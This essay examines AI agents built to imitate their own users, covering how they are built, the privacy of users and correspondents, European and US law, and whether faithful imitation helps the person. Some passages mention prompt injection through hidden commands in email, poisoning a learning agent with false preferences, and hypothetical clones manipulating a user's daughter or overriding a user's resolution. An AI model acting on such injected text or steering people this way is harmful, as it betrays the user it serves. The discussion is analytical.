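# Privacy and user control when a language model is built to imitate its own user

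## How a language model is made to imitate one person

An imitation agent is a program that writes or decides as one particular person would. It runs on a general-purpose large language model, which takes in a stretch of text, called the prompt, and continues it. The agent imitates a person by using their data, which may include messages, diaries, goals, test results and an account of their own life. Researchers also call these agents AI clones, digital twins and self-clones. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) defines a digital twin narrowly, as a model that uses one individual's real responses to answer new questions as that individual would. *CloneMem* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a broader system that simulates a person's thoughts and behaviour and can deal with other people as their proxy.

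The user is the person who supplies the data and whom the agent imitates. Their stored messages, notes, diaries and posts make up the personal archive, which also holds the words, and often the secrets, of the user's correspondents. A company, called the provider, usually runs the model or stores the archive. Builders judge the agent by its fidelity, meaning how closely its words or choices match the user's.

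A personalised assistant may use the same archive as an imitation agent, but it adapts to a user's preferences and acts for them without trying to pass for them. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) contrasts tools "customized for you" with agents that "replicate you". An assistant with a record of its user's dislike of early flights can book a late one and identify itself as software in the email. An imitation agent answers the user's brother in the user's own phrasing, and the brother may never learn that software wrote the reply. Some assistants are close to imitation agents, such as those that draft replies in the user's style. Still, the two kinds of agent need different amounts of private material. Booking the flight takes a few preferences, while almost any detail of the user's life might make an imitation a little more convincing.

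### Four ways to build one

The simplest method is to describe the person in the prompt. The builder writes a profile, or has a model write one, and puts it before every question with an instruction to answer as this person. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) compares two such prompts. The first contains 34 background variables about a survey respondent. The second adds a summary of the respondent's earlier answers, which OpenAI's GPT-5.4 wrote once for each respondent.

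The model retains nothing from the profile after it replies, so the software sends the whole text again with the next request. The data is therefore stored in a file kept by the user or the application, and in any records the provider keeps of requests. Deleting it means erasing both, along with any older material from which a model wrote the profile. Nothing needs to be removed from the model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine its output, because the profile doesn't change them.

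A decade of messages is usually too long to paste into a prompt, and a summary loses the wording. Retrieval avoids both problems by searching the archive at the moment of reply and adding only the passages it finds to the prompt. The builder first cuts the archive into short passages. In the most common version, software then converts each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for passages with similar meanings, and stores the embeddings in an index. When a new message arrives, the software converts the current conversation in the same way and fetches the passages with the closest embeddings. A simpler version, which *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* also includes, looks for shared words instead.

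With retrieval, the user's data is stored in the original archive, the stored passages, the index, and the provider's record of each prompt. A single conversation can be removed because each index entry belongs to an identifiable passage, but someone has to find all of that conversation's passages and delete them from all four places.

A running memory also rewrites the archive as it grows. In *Bi-Mem* (2026), for example, the software groups the record into scenes, then instructs a model to distil them into a profile with five headings: basic information, interests, personality, values and relationships. It then instructs the model to return to each scene and add any link to the profile that the scene doesn't mention. The memory therefore comes to include sentences the user never wrote, including claims about their values and relationships.

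This rewriting reduces accuracy. Hu and colleagues tested memory systems on the diaries, posts and messages of ten invented people, covering one to three years each. Plain retrieval over the unaltered texts mostly did better than two systems that reorganise what they store, A-Mem and Mem0. In one typical setting, plain retrieval found 27.5% of the relevant texts, A-Mem 26.9% and Mem0 17.5%. Hu and colleagues suspect that summarising removes the detail that ties a memory to its source. If so, the same loss makes deletion harder. Erasing a message leaves in place any conclusion the software has already derived from it, and unless each note refers to its sources, nobody can be sure which notes to remove. The safe course is to discard the whole memory and rebuild it from the remaining texts.

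Fine-tuning changes the model itself. The builder pairs messages sent to the user with the user's replies, then trains the model further on these pairs until its replies resemble the user's. In *Individual Turing Test*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) did this with 72,652 of a volunteer's private messages from about ten years. Retraining all the weights made the model markedly worse, so they used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of extra ones. They also built versions that used retrieval, a running memory, or combinations of these methods.

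Fine-tuning was better at capturing the tone of the volunteer's everyday chat, while retrieval and memory were better at capturing opinions and preferences. When asked about favourite films, the fine-tuned model gave a short reply in roughly the volunteer's manner but named only genres. The retrieval version mentioned *The Lord of the Rings*, but in generic phrasing.

Fine-tuning spreads the influence of the messages across the trained weights, and no single weight corresponds to a single message. An owner can delete a whole LoRA file and leave the original model intact, but to remove one correspondent, the builder has to drop that person's messages from the training set and train again. Guo and colleagues got their best imitations by combining fine-tuning with retrieval or memory. A builder who wants the highest fidelity therefore has a reason to keep the data in all of these forms at once,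 which also makes removal hardest.

### Why builders add a life story

People seldom tell their friends where they grew up or what they studied, because their friends already know. While building their system, Wellyanto and colleagues noticed that core biographical facts rarely turned up in the chat logs, and that adding an autobiography seemed to fill the gap. This is only their impression, since they never tested the system without the autobiography. They mention only facts, but basic values probably go unstated between friends for much the same reason.

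A self-narrative fills the gap. It is the story a person tells about who they are, how they became so and what they want. The idea comes from the personality psychologist Dan McAdams, who calls it narrative identity. In *What Do We Know When We Know a Person?*, McAdams (1995) uses the example of a woman he met at a dinner party to describe three levels of knowing someone. The first level is traits such as extraversion, which are indispensable but on their own give only a "psychology of the stranger". The second is personal concerns, which include what she is striving for, how she copes and what she values in a particular role or period of life. The third is identity, an inner story that joins the past as she reconstructs it, the present as she sees it and the future she expects.

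McAdams (2022), in *Narrative Identity and the Redemptive Self*, traces the idea of identity as a life story to a 1982 graduate seminar, where he and his students could not say what Erik Erikson's concept of identity would look like if they could see it. He eventually decided it would look like a story, with scenes, characters and a plot. He now thinks his early work treated life stories too much as finished tales stored in the head, when they change and take shape in the telling. A builder who gives an agent the user's autobiography as a file repeats that simplification, because the file holds the story as the user told it at one time and stays the same until somebody edits it.

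*Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas* (Kang, Moon and colleagues, 2025) cites McAdams's idea of narrative identity as the reason for giving a model first-person backstories in the form of long interviews. It found that both the length and the consistency of the story mattered. An earlier paper, *Virtual Personas for Language Models via an Anthology of Backstories* (Moon, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2024), compared life stories with the usual lists of demographic traits. Models given a story came up to 18% closer to the spread of answers that real Americans gave in national surveys. But language models had invented the people in both sets of stories, and the comparison was between groups, so the closer match does not show that a story makes a model more like the person who tells it.

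Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, beginning with a request for their life story. In the current version of the study, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 predicts each person's answers to a standard social survey. It was right 60.4% of the time with demographic facts alone and 69.4% with the interview. The participants themselves, asked again two weeks later, repeated 79.5% of their own answers. A life story was therefore more useful than a short list of traits, but a long set of the person's answers to other survey questions worked as well as the interview (69.3%), and a bullet-point summary of the interview worked nearly as well (68.7%). A one-paragraph self-portrait was no better than demographic facts alone (59.7%).

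Two other studies rewrote existing answers as a narrative without adding information. Choi, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Pay What LLM Wants*, gave models the questionnaire answers of 522 Koreans and asked what each person would pay for a concert or an exhibition. Turning the answers into a biography brought no significant gain. Kinzinger and Hartmann studied 500 members of a German household panel. When they supplied all the available information, the raw questions and answers worked better than a narrative summary in all three models they tried.

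Stories most likely help the model because of what people disclose in them, and the narrative form adds little. All of this evidence concerns answers to questions, so it may not apply to tone of voice in conversation. If this explanation is right, users can't protect much of their privacy by providing a dry summary instead of a personal story, because the summary works almost as well and reveals almost as much.

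### A worked example

The system in *Who are you?* shows the parts together. Wellyanto and colleagues built it to play the Personal Imitation Game, in which somebody chats with two hidden players and has to say which of them is a particular friend. The friend in question was the paper's lead author, who supplied his own data. (His friends picked him over the system in 13 of 20 rounds, too close to chance to settle anything.)

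His archive contained 434,085 messages from 2013 to 2024, in 4,637 conversations on six platforms. Almost two thirds came from Facebook Messenger, and the rest from Apple's iMessage, Instagram, WhatsApp and the dating apps Tinder and Hinge. Collecting them took patience but no special access. He copied the iMessages from a database on his own computer, used WhatsApp's export function, and asked the other platforms for his data, which privacy law obliges them to hand over. The dating apps released only the messages he had sent, but the other sources included both sides of the conversations. He had written 38.9% of the archive, and the other messages, about 265,000, came from 2,949 friends, relatives, colleagues and former partners.

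He also added three descriptions of himself. A 120-item personality test took him about twenty minutes, and software turned the scores into phrases such as "a bit cheerful". A style profile listed his habits of vocabulary, syntax, spelling and emoji. The profile helped with small things like "ok2", Indonesian slang that the model had rendered as a typing error until the profile explained it. Finally, he spent an hour writing a 2,400-word autobiography covering his education, friendships and formative experiences, and his ethical, religious and political views.

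The system used retrieval and no fine-tuning. Each time a new message appeared in the game, the system searched the archive for the 50 most similar passages, each about 500 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one). It then built a new prompt of roughly 31,000 tokens for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro.

| Part of the prompt | Tokens, about | Share | Who wrote it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages from the archive | 25,000 | 81% | The user and his correspondents |
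| Autobiography | 3,300 | 11% | The user |
| Instructions for imitating him | 1,500 | 5% | The builders |
| Style profile | 600 | 2% | The builders, from his self-assessment |
| Personality scores | 400 | 1% | Software, from his test answers |
| State of the game and current chat | 130 | under 1% | The game software and the players |

Nobody counted how much of the retrieved text came from other people. If the passages resembled the archive as a whole, other people wrote about 15,000 tokens of it, more than three times the length of everything the user had written or reported about himself. The correspondents' words showed the model what he was replying to, but each request, even for one line of chat about a runaway train, sent a large amount of their private conversation to the provider.

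Wellyanto and colleagues took more care over the privacy of the messages than most builders would. The raw messages never left the lead author's device. He filtered out sensitive conversations by hand, replaced senders' names with codes and deleted the key linking the two before sending the messages to his Google accounts for indexing and prompting. At the end of the study, the team destroyed the processed messages and the index. Because they had not trained a model on the messages, nobody, including the team, could run the system again. Removing one correspondent's messages while the system was running would have been harder, because the deleted key was the simplest way to find them.

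How the system imitated the man also depended on which parts of his archive it used. An early prototype that drew only on his WhatsApp messages, mostly to family, was polite and reserved, while one that drew only on Tinder was aggressively flirtatious. The finished system combined material from all six platforms, so a passage from a conversation with one person could influence a reply to another.

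An agent that imitates its user raises three concerns: exposure, consent and control. The archive and the prompts collect details of the user's life in a few files, and their contents may reach the provider, an intruder or whoever is chatting with the agent. The lead author could consent to the use of his own ten-year diary, but 2,949 other people had a part in it, and they had written to him, not to a machine that would speak as him. Control, or user agency, is the user's power to decide what the agent knows, says and does, and to go on defining who they are after a program has started answering under their name.

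## Whose permission is needed, in argument and in law

An imitation agent needs its user's permission, but whether it needs anyone else's depends on why it is wrong to pass on private information. Wellyanto and colleagues use contextual integrity, an account of privacy by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, to answer that question.

### Following one private message

*Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (Nissenbaum, 2004) examines public surveillance, such as shopper cards and closed-circuit cameras, which record people who may be hiding nothing. The leading theories of privacy dealt poorly with such cases. Nissenbaum proposes that privacy depends on the norms of the setting in which people share information, and describes two kinds. Norms of appropriateness cover what kind of information belongs in a setting. *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)* (Zimmer, 2005) gives the example that people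 tell a doctor about their physical condition and a financial adviser about their salary, but not the other way round. Norms of distribution cover where the information may go afterwards.

*Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) divides the norms for information flow into five parts: the subject (the person the information is about), the sender, the recipient, the type of information and the "transmission principle" (the terms on which it passes). Nobody can judge a flow of information without knowing all five. Privacy in this sense is different from secrecy. A taxpayer who reports her earnings to the tax office loses no privacy. A friend who repeats the details of someone's troubled marriage breaches a norm, even if he learned them openly.

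Suppose a woman named Lena messages her brother that she has stopped drinking and asks him not to tell their mother. Six years later, he builds an agent that imitates him and retrieves his old messages. When their mother writes to ask what to bring to dinner, the agent finds Lena's message and replies that it might be kinder to Lena to skip the wine.

| | Lena's message | The prompt | The agent's reply |
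|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Lena | Lena and her brother | Lena |
| Sender | Lena | Software acting for her brother | Software using her brother's name |
| Recipient | Her brother | The provider | Their mother |
| Type of information | News about her health | A sample of how the two of them talk | A hint about her health |
| Terms | In confidence | The provider's terms of service | None that Lena knows of |

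On Nissenbaum's account, the problem begins with the prompt, which gives Lena's words to a company she did not write to, on terms she has never seen. That would be so even if the agent had answered "bring dessert". A test that looked only for leaked secrets would miss this, because it would find fault only with the reply. A messaging company may have stored the same words for years, but it did so to deliver them, and Lena chose to use it.

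Inference makes the case harder. In her 2019 paper, Nissenbaum asks whether the norms for simpler data are sufficient for the conclusions that software draws from it. Lena told her brother one fact, but a model with ten years of her messages might infer how often she had relapsed, or that her marriage was in trouble. No norm between siblings covers such inferences.

Contextual integrity can't settle every case, since norms grow out of practice and there has been very little practice with imitation agents. Nissenbaum judges new practices by the purposes and values of the setting. An agent that helped a man with a failing memory keep in touch with his sister might pass that test, but one that answered her messages so that he never had to read them probably would not.

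### What the user can agree to

Even the user's own consent is hard to give properly. The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016) requires consent to be "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous". Nissenbaum (2011), in *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online*, argues that clearer privacy policies cannot fix this kind of consent, because it depends on people being able to understand every relevant fact when they agree.

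*Can AI be Consentful?* (Pistilli and Trevelin, 2025) argues that generative AI makes this worse. A voice actor may license her recordings for audiobooks, but a model trained on them can also produce a political endorsement in her voice. The user of an imitation agent is somewhat better placed, because imitation is the agent's declared purpose. Still, he agrees to a kind of output before seeing any of it, and what the agent says will depend on questions nobody has asked yet.

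He can't foresee what a company will infer, either. Pistilli and Trevelin give the example of Target, an American retailer whose software identified pregnant customers from purchases such as vitamins and unscented products. A father complained about the baby advertisements his teenage daughter was receiving, then found out that she was pregnant. A personal archive contains much more information than a shopping list, and each new model can extract more from the same text. Park and colleagues' participants gave their life stories for a study that first appeared in 2024, and a model that did not exist at the time now uses those stories to predict their answers.

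Consent is also hard to withdraw. The GDPR lets people withdraw it at any time, but Pistilli and Trevelin doubt that developers can honour a withdrawal once training has spread someone's data through a model's weights. Researchers have proposed "machine unlearning" to address this. One method, SISA, divides the training data into pieces, so that a deletion requires retraining on only one of them. It takes a lot of computation at scale, and it can't retract text that the model has already produced.

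These difficulties are most severe for large general models trained on data from millions of people, and milder for most imitation agents, which keep the user's data separate from the general model. Even then, the user cannot take back what the agent has already sent to other people or what the provider has used to train its general models. A user who wants to be able to withdraw their data therefore has reason to prefer retrieval to fine-tuning, and to choose a provider that does not train on prompts.

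Pistilli and Trevelin also describe an "autonomy trap", in which a free choice today reduces a person's freedom later. Someone who consents to a synthetic version of himself may find that it acts against his values while other people treat its words as his. So a single agreement at the start can authorise building and storing the agent, but it is a poor justification for each thing the agent later says.

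### What correspondents can claim

Lena is in a worse position than her brother, because nobody asked for her permission. Her case fits the legal idea of implied confidentiality, a duty to keep a secret that arises from the circumstances and needs no written promise. Hartzog (2012), in *The Life, Death, and Revival of Implied Confidentiality*, finds that the idea has deep legal roots but that the law has largely ignored it in the digital era. Courts have looked for physical or contextual signs that information was shared in confidence, and websites often lack them. Lena gave a clearer sign than most people do, because she asked her brother to keep the secret. Most private messages contain no such request, because their writers take discretion for granted.

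One reply is that people have always reread the letters they receive, quoted them to friends and learned from them how to answer the next one. If Lena has no right to stop her brother from remembering what she wrote to him, it is hard to see why she should have a right to stop his software from using it.

However, the recipient of a letter isn't entirely free to quote it. The recipient owns the paper, but the writer normally keeps the copyright in the words. In 1987 J. D. Salinger used that rule to block a biography that drew on his unpublished letters, which their recipients had given to university libraries. The comparison with memory is a much stronger reply. A man who has learned tact from his sister's confidences doesn't have to account to anyone for it. But his memory puts no copy of her words on a company's server, where an intruder or a court order could reach it, and he decides each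 time whether to bring the subject up. Both differences are smaller if the agent runs on his own computer and shows its drafts only to him. Used that way, it seems to need Lena's permission about as much as rereading her words does.

Another reply is that if every correspondent had a veto, few people could build an imitation agent. The user would have to trace old colleagues and dating matches. In *Who are you?*, some of the lead author's friends had died. A hostile former partner could forbid a man to use his own half of a conversation. Wellyanto and colleagues accept that asking first won't work for decade-old archives or people who have disappeared. They treat notice as the minimum and leave open whether people should have to opt in or opt out. They would have messaging platforms handle refusals, since the platform can contact the other person.

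Leaving out everything the correspondents wrote does not fully protect their privacy, because the user's own messages repeat their secrets. For example, "I'm sorry about the biopsy" discloses the biopsy. Leaving out the correspondents' messages also leaves the model without the remarks the user was replying to.

The objection rules out a universal veto, but much of the correspondents' claim still holds. Contextual integrity requires information to flow on the terms under which people shared it, which doesn't always require their consent. By that standard, a correspondent's silence could reasonably count as permission for private drafting, but it would be a weak basis for training a model or disclosing information to third parties. Someone who does object should be able to have their own conversation left out.

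### Public posts and the charge of solutionism

Some people are imitated without supplying an archive. In *Clones in the Machine*, Brooke (2025) criticises researchers who copy people's online histories to simulate them. In the study she discusses, the researchers downloaded the histories of more than 10,000 users, rebuilt the network through which those users had shared misinformation, and changed its algorithms to see the effect. The ethics board did not require explicit consent because the data was public.

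Brooke replies that publishing a post is different from agreeing to a replica. People choose what to say in a post, while a replica predicts what they would do in situations they have never entered. Nissenbaum's original paper supports her, since its main argument is that privacy norms still apply in public.

Brooke calls digital cloning an example of "AI solutionism", the assumption that technology can resolve complex social problems. Cloning offers researchers insight into human behaviour without involving the people themselves, but she thinks it loses much of the behaviour they want to study. For instance, people express political opinions differently in a private group and in a public thread, and a clone that treats all their posts alike will miss the difference. It may also overstate what they say often and overlook what they read silently or have stopped believing.

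Brooke's argument about consent is stronger than her argument about accuracy. Experiments are needed to show how well clones capture people, and her short position paper reports none. Better clones would answer her complaint about accuracy but make her complaint about consent more serious. Her charge of solutionism extends fairly naturally to consumer products. Someone who can't keep up with his messages may have too many people expecting instant answers, and an agent that answers instantly will leave that expectation in place. Brooke's own remedies are partly technical too. They include data repositories to which people contribute voluntarily and "dynamic consent", a dashboard where people can keep revising their permission.

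### European law: the user's exemption and the provider's duties

The GDPR does not apply to what an individual does in "a purely personal or household activity". Its recitals, which guide interpretation but are not binding, give correspondence and social networking as examples. Lena's brother can probably export his messages and build an agent for family use without falling under the regulation. If the agent answers his customers, the exemption no longer covers him. The same is likely if he lets anyone on the internet talk to it, because the EU's Court of Justice decided in 2003 that the exemption did not cover a Swedish woman who described her fellow church volunteers on an open web page. The exemption only means that this particular regulation does not govern what he does and, as Wellyanto and colleagues point out, it does not grant permission.

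The GDPR's exemption for personal or household use does not cover the company Lena's brother uses. The recitals state that the regulation applies to businesses "which provide the means" for such processing, so the provider needs a legal basis for handling Lena's message. Her brother's contract or consent may cover his own data, but Lena has no contract with the company and has not consented. The most plausible basis left is "legitimate interest", which allows a company to use personal data without consent if it passes a test.

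The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, set out that test for AI in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). The company must have a lawful, clearly stated and real interest. It must need the data and have no less intrusive way to achieve the same end. The interests of the people concerned must not outweigh the company's, and this depends partly on what those people could reasonably expect. The regulators would consider whether the data was public, where it came from and whether the person has any relationship with the company.

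Lena wrote privately, has no relationship with the provider and does not know that it has her words, so this last part of the test should favour her. A provider could improve its position by removing correspondents' passages from prompts or by processing messages on the user's own device. It might have trouble showing that it needs the raw messages, because Park and colleagues' models predicted people's survey answers nearly as well from a bullet-point summary of an interview as from the full transcript. Copying someone's tone of voice is probably a better reason to keep the full text.

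Data about health, religion, politics or sexual life falls under a stricter rule, and legitimate interest is not enough to justify processing it. The Board's opinion cites a 2023 judgment against Meta, in which the Court of Justice considered sensitive and ordinary data collected together. If a company can't separate the two when it collects them, one sensitive item makes the whole set unlawful to process, unless an exception applies. Almost any ten-year archive would contain such an item about somebody other than the user. A strict reading of the judgment would therefore rule out most cloud-based imitation agents. But it would also threaten ordinary webmail, and the case concerned Meta's own data collection, so a court might well hesitate to extend the judgment that far. The Board left this issue out of its analysis.

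### Access, portability and erasure

The GDPR gives people rights against a "controller", the person or organisation that decides why and how to use their data. If the provider is the controller, its position towards the three groups is roughly this:

| Right | User | Correspondent | Person imitated without permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | A copy of their data, including what the software has inferred about them | Can ask whether the provider has their data and where it came from | The same, once they know which provider to ask |
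| Portability | A machine-readable copy of data they supplied | None over messages that the user uploaded | None over data that others supplied |
| Erasure | Can withdraw consent and require deletion | Can object, and require deletion unless the provider has overriding grounds | The same, or can require deletion because the use was unlawful |

The rights of access and portability help a user collect the archive, and portability lets him take his messages to a rival provider. Portability does not cover inferences, such as the profile that the old provider's software derived from those messages. The regulators' 2017 guidance on portability also protects people like Lena, whose data a user may transfer along with his own. The new provider may handle her messages only under the user's sole control and for his personal or household needs. It may not use them for its own purposes, which would seem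 to include training its general model.

A correspondent may struggle to find anyone to ask. The household exemption covers the user, and a provider that only follows the user's instructions could call itself a "processor", which has no direct duty to fulfil these rights. Privacy measures can also get in the way. If a builder has replaced names with codes and deleted the key, it may be unable to identify the correspondent, and the GDPR lets a controller in that position refuse these requests until the person supplies enough information to be found. The material may still be personal data. The Icelandic Data Protection Authority's *EDPB sheds light on anonymisation and web scraping* (2026) summarises new European guidelines under which data may be personal if somebody can single out a record, link it to other data or use it to infer something about an individual. A long run of intimate messages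 lends itself to all three. The GDPR gives no rights to people who have died, although member states can make their own rules.

### When the data is inside a model

Deletion would mean little if a provider could erase a user's messages and keep a model trained on them. The EDPB's opinion largely rules this out for imitation agents, because a model designed to supply personal data about the people in its training set cannot count as anonymous. The opinion's example is a generative model fine-tuned on recordings of one person to mimic their voice. Regulators must decide case by case whether other models trained on personal data are anonymous. A model qualifies only if the chance of extracting someone's data from it, or of obtaining that data through ordinary questions, is insignificant.

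The example concerns speech, but the same reasoning applies to a model fine-tuned on someone's messages to mimic their writing. The weights would then be the user's personal data, subject to the rights of access and erasure. The model is built to imitate Lena's brother, so a regulator would have to ask separately whether anyone could obtain Lena's information from it.

In *Digital Doppelgangers*, Methuku and Myakala (2025) ask whether a company may keep derivative versions of a clone after the user deletes it. They think the GDPR may not fully cover a clone already in wide use. On the Board's reasoning, a derivative that still imitates the user is still the user's data, and the provider would need a legal basis to keep it. Methuku and Myakala's worry is better founded for copies that have passed to other companies or countries. The GDPR requires a controller to tell recipients of the data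 about an erasure where feasible, but not every copy can be traced.

The opinion also considers models that a developer trained unlawfully. If the developer then makes the model truly anonymous, the GDPR no longer applies to it, and the unlawful training does not make its later use unlawful. But a model can't be made anonymous and still imitate a specific person. A company that deploys another developer's model should first make an appropriate check that the developer trained it lawfully, so a business that hosts clones made by other people can't simply rely on their assurances.

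Similar principles would help someone imitated from public posts. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), which the Board adopted in July as a draft for public consultation, acknowledge that scraping often takes place without people's knowledge. Such a person may therefore have a strong right to object without knowing that their posts were scraped.

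EU governments now want to make AI companies' legal position more secure. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October that they had agreed a negotiating position on changes to the GDPR. According to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), a new article would expressly allow companies to rely on legitimate interest when they process personal data to develop or operate AI. Many already do, but the legality of this has been disputed. White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reports that the governments would keep the existing definition of personal data. The campaign group noyb, in *AI* (2026), calls the plan "digital expropriation" and says it creates massive loopholes. The changes are not yet law, and the European Parliament expects to settle its own position only in February 2027. Companies relying on legitimate interest would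 still have to weigh the other person's interests, so the change would probably weaken a correspondent's objection without abolishing it.

### Weaker protection in the United States

The United States has no general equivalent of the GDPR. Pistilli and Trevelin describe a patchwork of sector-specific laws, built on ideas from contract and personal injury law, in which consent works mainly as a waiver of protection. California comes closer to the European model, but the deletion right in its Consumer Privacy Act can easily exclude correspondents. Residents can ask larger businesses to delete information the business collected *from* them. Lena's brother supplied her message, so on that wording she could ask what the company had collected about her but could not make it delete the message.

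Protection against the government is also weaker for data that someone else holds. In two cases from the 1970s, the Supreme Court held that people have no reasonable expectation of privacy in bank records or in the numbers they dial, because they voluntarily gave that information to a company. Courts have since narrowed this "third-party doctrine". A federal appeals court extended constitutional protection to the contents of stored email in 2010, and in 2018 the Supreme Court generally required a warrant for long-term records of a phone's location. An archive held by an AI company resembles stored email in some ways and business records in others, so it may not have the same protection as papers locked in a drawer at home. Lena would usually have no standing to challenge a search of her brother's account, even if the police were looking for her.

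### Laws on digital replicas

Several American states have passed laws about replicas of living people, mostly out of concern for actors and singers. Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 protects a person's name, photograph, voice and likeness. It also creates liability for distributing a tool whose main purpose is to produce someone's voice or likeness without authorisation. A California law of the same year makes a contract clause unenforceable if it lets a digital replica do work the performer would otherwise have done in person, lacks a reasonably specific description of the intended uses, and was agreed without a lawyer or union negotiating for the performer. This partly answers Pistilli and Trevelin's complaint about open-ended consent, at least for paid performers.

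Most imitation agents write text, but these laws chiefly cover how people look and sound. The NO FAKES Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in 2024 and again in 2025, defines a digital replica as a highly realistic representation of someone's voice or visual likeness. An agent that texts exactly as Lena's brother does, with no voice or picture, would not meet that definition. Copyright doesn't protect a writing style either. If somebody sold access to the agent under his name, he might have a claim for commercial use of his identity, and if they used it to obtain money by pretending to be him, fraud law would apply. These rules largely don't cover private imitation without his permission. Replica laws give correspondents almost no protection, since the agent doesn't imitate them.

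The EU's AI Act requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. This could help Lena's mother, as the person being addressed, but it gives neither Lena nor her brother any say over what the agent knows.

### A takedown notice for imitations

Wellyanto and colleagues propose letting people who discover an unauthorised imitation of themselves file an "identity infringement" claim, modelled on the takedown notices in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a 1998 American law. Under that Act, a copyright owner notifies the website hosting the infringing material, and the website must remove it promptly to keep its protection from liability. The person who posted the material can send a counter-notice, after which the website restores it unless the owner goes to court.

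The main advantage of the notice is speed, since someone whose clone is misleading their friends tonight can't wait for a regulator to investigate or a lawsuit to end. The notice would also cover text, which replica laws mostly leave out. Europeans can already demand erasure from a data controller, but a standard form and a host with a reason to comply would make that right easier to use.

Proof would be harder than in copyright, where someone can compare the copy with the original. Two brothers may write alike, and an agent that never gives a name may resemble several people. Claimants might have to hand over private messages to show that they are the person being imitated. Identity notices could also be abused, as copyright notices are. A politician could use one to remove a parody, or a former partner could use one to disable an agent that the user had built properly. A counter-notice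 would help with mistakes, provided the host did not have to reveal the user's archive to defend it. Correspondents would again have no obvious claim, because their complaint is about what the agent knows, not whom it resembles.

A notice also needs a recipient. Wellyanto and colleagues observe that a motivated individual could build something like their system, and that person could run it without a public host. Slavkovik, Stachl and colleagues (2021) warn in *Digital Voodoo Dolls* that deleting a profile a company has assembled from someone's data traces without their knowledge may achieve little, because anyone with the same ingredients can make another. For an imitation agent, the ingredients are the archive and the posts. A takedown would remove the clone now talking to a person's friends, but the person would also have to get the data back to prevent another.

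## Whether a faithful imitation strengthens or weakens the person imitated

An imitation agent could comply with every law and still be bad for its user, even if he consents freely, the provider keeps his archive safe and no correspondent objects. The agent would answer his messages and make his smaller decisions much as he would. After a few years, he may have more control over his life because he has time for the decisions he cares about, or less because software trained on his past makes the rest.

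### An agent that shares its user's values

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer who has experimented with language models for years, expects the user to gain from a faithful imitation. In *Guardian Angels* (Branwen, 2026), he proposes training a model on everything available about one person until it shares their values, then letting it screen their messages and direct other software agents for them.

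He starts with the problems with ordinary chatbots. Companies give them the same agreeable personality for everybody, and can earn more by replacing workers than by making them somewhat faster. A chatbot also follows instructions from almost anyone, so an attacker who hides a command in an email may get it to send out the user's passwords. Correcting it does little good, because its weights stay the same and it can repeat the mistake later.

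Economists would call part of this a principal-agent problem, which arises when someone (the principal) relies on another party (the agent) whose interests differ from their own. Branwen proposes making the two as alike as possible. The agent would train on the user's emails, chat logs and other records, and keep training as new text arrived. The builder could run several separately trained versions of the model and treat disagreement between them as a sign of uncertainty. When unsure, the agent would ask the user, then train on the answer. Branwen expects the agent to ask many questions at first, but eventually only a few hard ones each day. He thinks this could make the agent more than 99% autonomous without a general solution to aligning AI with human values.

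Branwen sets three principles for an agent that imitates its user. Enhancement means the agent makes the user more capable and never becomes a way for somebody else to replace them. Mental sovereignty means nobody, including the company that built the agent, uses it to steer the user. Branwen wants no company's code of values inside a private chatbot, though one may suit a public chatbot. Self-actualisation means the agent helps the user develop their character and ideals, partly because a person with half-formed values gives it little worth imitating.

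Branwen has a stake in the argument as the sole founder of Guardian Angel Intelligence, a start-up founded to build these agents. He would begin by selling subscriptions to executives, researchers and other heavy users for whom $1,000 a month is a small expense. The essay is more a proposal than a report of results. In the summer of 2026 he was exploring a first prototype, to be trained on about a gigabyte of his own writing. He would consider it promising if it could turn a one-sentence topic into an essay he was willing to publish unchanged.

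He openly speculates that an agent with one person's settled identity would read and ignore a command in an email, as that person would a phishing message. One reader who commented on the essay expects attackers to adapt by supplying false information about the user's preferences instead of giving orders. The design is open to this because the agent never stops learning about its user.

### From predicting a person to helping them

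Branwen defines a person by their personality, values and preferences, and gives little weight to their memories. If a model captures the first three, he writes, "you can trust it as much as you trust yourself".

One of Branwen's own examples shows why that may not be enough. His great-aunt received so many scam calls that she no longer trusted herself on the phone, and everything now went through her daughter. Branwen fears he will soon be in the same position, facing scams written by AI. But the daughter could help because she was better at spotting scams, and a copy of the great-aunt would have been as easy to fool as the great-aunt herself.

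Branwen would reply that the agent copies the user's values and adds skill, producing what the user would have produced "but with higher quality". Another reader objects that this phrase passes over nearly all of the alignment problem. If engineers could make someone's copy much more capable without distorting its values, they would already have solved most of that problem. The same reader doubts that a copy is its user's ally "by definition", as Branwen puts it, because many preferences refer to the person who has them. For example, a father may want to be the one his daughter confides in. An agent with an exact copy of that preference would try to get her to confide in the agent.

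Predicting what someone will do differs most from helping them when they are trying to change. One reader asks whether the agent of a woman addicted to online sports betting should find her better odds or help her stop. Suppose this woman, Nadia, has an archive of eight years of messages, in which friends invited her to join a bet 200 times and she accepted 190 times. She had sworn off betting three times, lasting less than a month each time, before she swore off it again two weeks ago. On Saturday, ten minutes before kick-off, a friend offers her a share in a bet.

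A model that only counted her past replies would put the chance of a yes at 95%. A better model would consider both the new resolution and how the last three turned out, and might still predict that she would give in. More accuracy doesn't help Nadia, because an accurate model also reproduces her weakness. Her resolution was a decision to do something her record made unlikely, not a forecast of her own behaviour. If an agent accepts the bet for her, it imitates her well but breaks her resolution.

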